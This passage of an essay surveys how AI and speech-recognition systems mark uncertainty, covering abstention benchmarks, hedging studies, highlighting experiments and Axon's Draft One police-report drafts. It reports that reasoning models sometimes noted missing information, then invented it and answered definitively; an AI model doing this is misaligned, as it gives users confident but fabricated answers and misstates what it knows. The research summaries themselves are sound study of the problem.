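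Most models' rankings of their phrases were clearly less consistent across different sets of questions when sentences with no hedge were not counted as a phrase. For Qwen3-32B, leaving those sentences out lowered the correlation between rankings from 0.88 to 0.27, where 1 means identical.

Much of the information therefore comes from whether the model hedges at all, so one standard mark, like a transcriber's (?), might be nearly as informative as separate phrases like "perhaps", "probably" and "I believe". Readers would also be less likely to mistake it for politeness.

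### Questions that have no answer yet

Sometimes the doubt arises because the question leaves out necessary information. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dog owner whose vet has prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and who asks how much to give. The owner hasn't mentioned the dog's weight, and the right dose is 50 mg for a 10 kg dog but 150 mg for a 30 kg one.

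Their benchmark combines 20 datasets and contains more than 35,000 questions that a model shouldn't answer definitively. The questions may lack details, rest on false premises, have unclear intentions, involve outdated information, concern matters of opinion, or have no known answer. The researchers made some of them by deleting the background from maths and science problems.

None of the 20 models consistently did well, and larger versions of Llama abstained barely more often than smaller ones. Two models with extra training in reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the same models without it. They sometimes noted in their reasoning that information was missing, then made it up and gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly finds that reasoning models can detect internally that a problem has no solution and still fail to say so.

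These results come from models such as GPT-4o and o1, which are now well out of date. The problem has probably shrunk since then, but *Twin Worlds* (August 2026) still describes reliable abstention as a challenge even for large models.

AbstentionBench also doesn't measure where in an answer a model marks doubt. It counts any response that avoids a direct answer as an abstention, including a caveat or a partial answer, so a vague disclaimer can score as well as "I need the dog's weight". It includes questions that models should answer, to catch those that refuse everything. *TIAR* (2026), a training method tested on the benchmark, uses a main score that falls when a model abstains needlessly or fails to abstain when it should.

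*PhantomBench* (2026) asks models about concepts that don't exist. Any confident explanation must be an invention, so nobody has to look up the right answer. *PhantomBench* found that a model's behavior on these questions reliably predicts its behavior on real but rare concepts.

### Asking instead of abstaining

The model's best response to the dog owner is to ask how much the dog weighs, since the owner knows or can find out. An interpreter can likewise ask for clarification while the witness is still on the stand.

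*EARS* (2026) describes two attempts to train models to do this. Learning to Clarify teaches a model when to ask what the user means instead of guessing. Abstain-R1 uses reinforcement learning to teach a model both to decline a request that lacks essential details and to ask for them. Asking matters because "I can't answer that" leaves the user to work out what was missing.

Asking the user helps only if they know the answer. Someone who wants to know when Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize can't supply the year, so a model that can't recall it should look it up or mark it as doubtful. A model therefore has to identify why it is uncertain. According to *EARS*, the ConfuseBench benchmark showed that models struggle to do this. Interpreters rarely do, because they can easily tell whether a noisy chair drowned out a word or a pronoun was ambiguous.

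### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents on how their models should behave. Anthropic asks Claude, in the constitution it published in January 2026, to be calibrated and open about how confident it is, and lists needless caveats among the faults of an overcautious assistant. OpenAI's rule of thumb, in the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, is that a model should mention uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, affect what the user does.

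Both companies' guidance favours specific doubts over general disclaimers. If every answer carries a warning, users have no reason to act differently on any of them, but if the warning is about a dose, they know to check it. Unlike Arizona's rules for court transcribers, though, neither company's guidance prescribes a standard mark or requires one at the doubtful word. A model could write three confident paragraphs, add that one of the dates may be wrong, and arguably still follow the guidance, but the reader would have to work out which date was in doubt.

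## Do readers use uncertainty marks well?

Even a well-placed uncertainty mark helps only if the reader acts on it. Ideally, readers would check the marked words, read the unmarked ones as carefully as before, and not lose trust in a text because some words are marked uncertain. Experiments show fairly consistently that readers pay more attention to marked words. They may also pay less attention to the rest, which can cancel the benefit.

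### Underlining doubtful words

Vertanen and Kristensson's *On the Benefits of Confidence Visualization in Speech Recognition* describes a 2008 experiment in which 16 people dictated short paragraphs to a computer and then tried to click on every error in the transcript. Half the time, the software underlined doubtful words in red, with a stronger red for greater doubt. It also underlined an empty space where it might have missed a word, like a transcriber's blank.

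The table shows the share of errors that people found. The first two rows compare the same kinds of error with and without visible underlining:

| | No underlining | Underlining |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Errors the software had doubts about | 81% | 92% |
| Errors it was confident about | 82% | 71% |
| All errors | 81% | 84% |

The improvement in the first row is clear. The drop in the second could be chance, but Vertanen and Kristensson think participants may have trusted the underlining and stopped checking the other words. Overall, underlining made no significant difference to how many errors people found or how long they took.

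If both changes are real, underlining gains 11 points on the errors it covers and loses 11 points on the others, so it helps overall only if it covers more than half of all errors. In this experiment it covered roughly 60%, which would explain why the overall gain was so small.

Recognisers now make fewer errors, but they still aren't good at locating them. Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025), in *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces*, tested nine systems, including Whisper and recognisers from Amazon and Google. They gave each system the best possible confidence threshold for each recording, which requires knowing the correct text. Even then, the systems flagged only 36–64% of their errors, and about half of the flagged words had been transcribed correctly. The researchers excluded omitted words, which have no confidence score,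 so the true share of errors flagged would be lower.

Those figures fall on both sides of the 50% break-even point, so it isn't surprising that underlining didn't help in the second part of the study. In that part, 36 German speakers corrected Whisper transcripts while the recording played, and they couldn't replay it. They removed 47% of the errors with no underlining, 48% when the software underlined about 4% of the words, and 45% when it underlined 13–21%.

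With moderate underlining, the odds that someone would edit an error were 2.6 times as high if it was underlined, though some of the underlined errors may have been easier to notice anyway. With heavy underlining, there was no clear difference, which fits transcribers' and interpreters' worry about marking too much.

Underlining didn't significantly lower people's opinion of the transcript. On a seven-point scale, they rated its quality 5.9 with no underlining, 5.8 with moderate underlining and 5.4 with heavy underlining. But of the 16 people who commented on the underlining, ten found it irritating and seven said they came to ignore it.

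### What better marks could do

Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, tested two kinds of mark on computer code. They asked 30 programmers to fix three short programs written by OpenAI's Codex. They had ten minutes for each program. One version highlighted tokens that Codex had given a low probability. Another highlighted tokens that at least four of six earlier programmers had changed. A third had no highlights.

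The low-probability highlights didn't help. Codex may give a variable name a low probability only because many other names would work, just as "physicist" got a moderate score in the sentence about Marie Curie. Highlights based on earlier edits worked better. Programmers changed 65% of those tokens when they saw the highlights and 47% when they didn't. They also finished in 8.6 minutes on average, compared with 9.6 with low-probability highlights and 9.3 with no highlights, although the difference between 8.6 and 9.3 could be chance.

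The study gives no sign that highlights made programmers careless about the unmarked code. Programmers with highlights left 87% of unhighlighted tokens alone. Those without highlights left 79% of all tokens alone, but that figure includes the tokens that most needed changing. The other published figures imply that they also left about 87% of the remaining tokens alone.

These marks were unusually good because they came from people who had fixed the same three programs. The result therefore shows what accurate marks might achieve, not what current software can do. Even so, some participants didn't know whether a highlight meant they should delete or add something. A transcriber's (PHONETIC) is clearer, because it means the spelling needs checking.

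### Readers who can't hear the recording

A deaf person reading captions can't check a doubtful word against the sound, so an uncertainty mark can only prompt them to rely on the word less or ask the speaker. Berke, Caulfield and Huenerfauth (2017), in *Deaf and Hard-of-Hearing Perspectives on Imperfect Automatic Speech Recognition*, studied these marks for one-on-one meetings, where asking is fairly easy. Even there, some people who tried the marks preferred captions without them, according to Kuhn and colleagues' review of earlier research.

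Other researchers have highlighted the words that readers should focus on. In one study described in the same review, highlighting the words most likely to be correct improved comprehension, but in others coloured text had no significant benefit. When Kafle, Yeung and Huenerfauth tested highlighting important words, readers favoured captions with 5–15% of the words highlighted. It might be best to mark doubt only on important words, such as a time or a "not", because readers of live captions have little time to consider each mark.

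Blind users need a mark they can hear. *Using Confidence Scores to Improve Eyes-free Detection of Speech Recognition Errors* (2024) tests slowing down the playback at uncertain words.

### Hedges and gaps in chatbot answers

People respond strongly to a chatbot's wording. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer introduced by different phrases:

| Phrase | How often people relied on the answer |
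| --- | --- |
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

Every figure is a multiple of 4%, which suggests only about 25 responses per phrase, so the exact order means little. But readers clearly take hedges as signs of how confident the writer is, which is a problem if models use the same phrase for different levels of confidence. In research described by UC Irvine (2025), people also had more confidence in longer explanations, even when the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate.

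Hedges can improve people's decisions. *Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025) cites a 2024 paper which found that first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but" reduced overreliance on AI. In the experiment, 404 people answered yes-or-no medical questions, most of them with help from an AI system that was wrong half the time. People got 64% right with unhedged AI answers, 73% when the AI sometimes hedged in the first person, and 74% with no AI. The hedges therefore prevented most of the harm from an unreliable AI, but didn't make using it better than having no AI.

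The hedges also slightly lowered accuracy when the AI was right. People in the first-person group answered correctly 92% of the time when a correct AI answer had no hedge and 89% when it did. When the AI was wrong, a hedge raised their accuracy from 44% to 52%, so they were still wrong almost half the time despite an explicit warning. First-person hedges made people less willing to use the system.

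Do and Geyer's experiment suggests that a gap may work better than a highlight. They gave 148 of their colleagues at IBM four biographies each, written by ChatGPT, in which an average of 43% of the facts were wrong. Participants judged whether one statement about each subject was correct, and could check Wikipedia.

| Treatment of the biography | Correct judgements | Opened Wikipedia | Trust in the AI (1–5) |
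| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No marks | 78% | 58% | 3.2 |
| Wrong facts highlighted | 66% | 37% | 3.2 |
| Correct facts highlighted | 78% | 60% | 3.3 |
| Wrong facts replaced by "[..]" | 86% | 59% | 3.9 |
| Wrong facts made vaguer | 90% | 56% | 3.9 |

People made significantly better judgments with gaps or vaguer wording than with highlights on the wrong facts. The poor result for highlights is odd, since anyone who disbelieved every highlighted fact should have done very well. Perhaps some participants mistook the orange highlighting for emphasis. The differences in Wikipedia use could be due to chance, but the highlights didn't seem to encourage checking.

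The comparison is biased towards gaps, however, because people had identified the wrong facts by hand. If a model decided what to remove, it would also remove some true facts, and readers couldn't see what they were. Readers can still check a highlighted fact, though a gap still seems safer for a dose.

When Do and Geyer asked six people about possible designs, most preferred marking removed text with "[..]" to removing it without a mark. One explained that the remaining parts might not connect well, so readers should know something is missing.

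### Warnings that cover the whole text

Some medical records have no marks on individual words. They carry only a general warning, like the one The Joint Commission reproduces, that readers should use context to spot errors.

The warning is true, but it applies equally to every word in a record, so readers can't tell which words to check. They can't tell which records to check either, because the same text can appear on all of them. The Joint Commission cites a study that found an average of 1.3 errors per emergency department note made with speech recognition, and 15% of the errors were clinically significant. That is about one significant error for every five notes.

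A careful reader would have to check every word, usually without the recording. The physician who dictated the note could do this much better, but the warning leaves it to the reader. Many readers will presumably stop noticing the warning, just as some of Kuhn and colleagues' participants stopped noticing underlining, even though it marked particular words.

Vasconcelos and colleagues heard a similar objection when they showed programmers a design with one confidence score for a whole program. Most disliked it because it wouldn't help them find errors. One pointed out that they would still have to debug any program that wasn't 100% correct.

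General notices can help keep track of documents. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, requires officers to state at the end of a report if they used Draft One, Axon's software for drafting police reports. EFF, an American digital rights group, found in 2025 that the office could therefore locate more than 3,000 such reports with a keyword search. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, couldn't produce a list of theirs. But the Palm Beach County notice doesn't show which sentences the software wrote.

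### Making someone fill the gap

Draft One also uses marks that officers can't simply ignore. It writes a draft from an officer's body camera audio and adds a bracketed [INSERT] statement where the recording lacks necessary information. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) explains how officers should complete the report. Axon says they get an error message if they try to submit it with an [INSERT] statement still in place.

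Police departments can also require a minimum amount of editing, or have the software plant absurd errors, such as a spy network of "highly trained squirrels", which officers must remove before submitting the report. Officers type their name under a statement that they have reviewed the report and are willing to testify to its accuracy. Axon's Spitzer-Williams told Police Magazine that the company wants "enough friction points" to make officers take the steps seriously.

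The software can check that a bracket has been removed, but not that the officer supplied the missing fact. EFF points out that officers can quickly delete the brackets. Deleting one leaves no visible gap, so a prosecutor who reads the text won't know that the software had prompted the officer for information.

An officer who doesn't remember the answer may also guess. Requiring officers to remove every bracket is like forbidding transcriptionists to leave blanks. Physicians have to resolve blanks too, but an officer may be trying to recall a detail they never noticed. It would be safer to offer "I don't know" as a standard answer and keep it in the final report.

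The brackets also mark only missing information. If the speech recogniser transcribes "fifteen" as "fifty", the draft can state the wrong number without a bracket. The ACLU (2024), a civil liberties group, warned that unclear body camera audio could cause such errors on top of those the language model makes. Axon advises officers to repeat what people tell them, because the camera picks up the officer's voice best. Like a nurse's read-back, this also lets the speaker correct a mistake.

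Planted errors such as a squirrel probably do little to help officers catch a wrong number, because an officer can spot a squirrel while skimming. Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* (2026) mentions a real error that was just as obvious, a Utah report in which an officer turned into a frog. A planted error in a street name or a time would better test whether officers read carefully. This should be fairly safe if the software blocks the report until the officer corrects the error.

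Little evidence shows whether any of these checks make reports more accurate. In 2025, EFF complained that Draft One was designed not to keep its original drafts, so nobody could measure how much officers changed. EFF also reported a bug that had let officers bypass the safeguards at least three times. The current guide mentions a way to view original drafts, so departments may now be able to count how often officers fill in a bracket and how often they delete it.

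Police and prosecutors disagree about software that uses AI to write police reports. Prosecutors in King County, Washington, told police they would not accept narratives written with AI, according to EFF. KGTV's *Police departments are turning to AI for help writing up their reports* (2026) reports that a small but growing number of Michigan departments use AI for reports, although a prosecutor there has urged caution.

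Careful checking also reduces the time savings that are the main reason to buy the software. Police in Anchorage, Alaska, dropped Draft One after it saved no time in a three-month trial, according to Techdirt's *Anchorage Police Department* (2025). A department that wants faster reports has a reason to switch off the optional checks, and its officers have a reason to delete brackets instead of filling them in.
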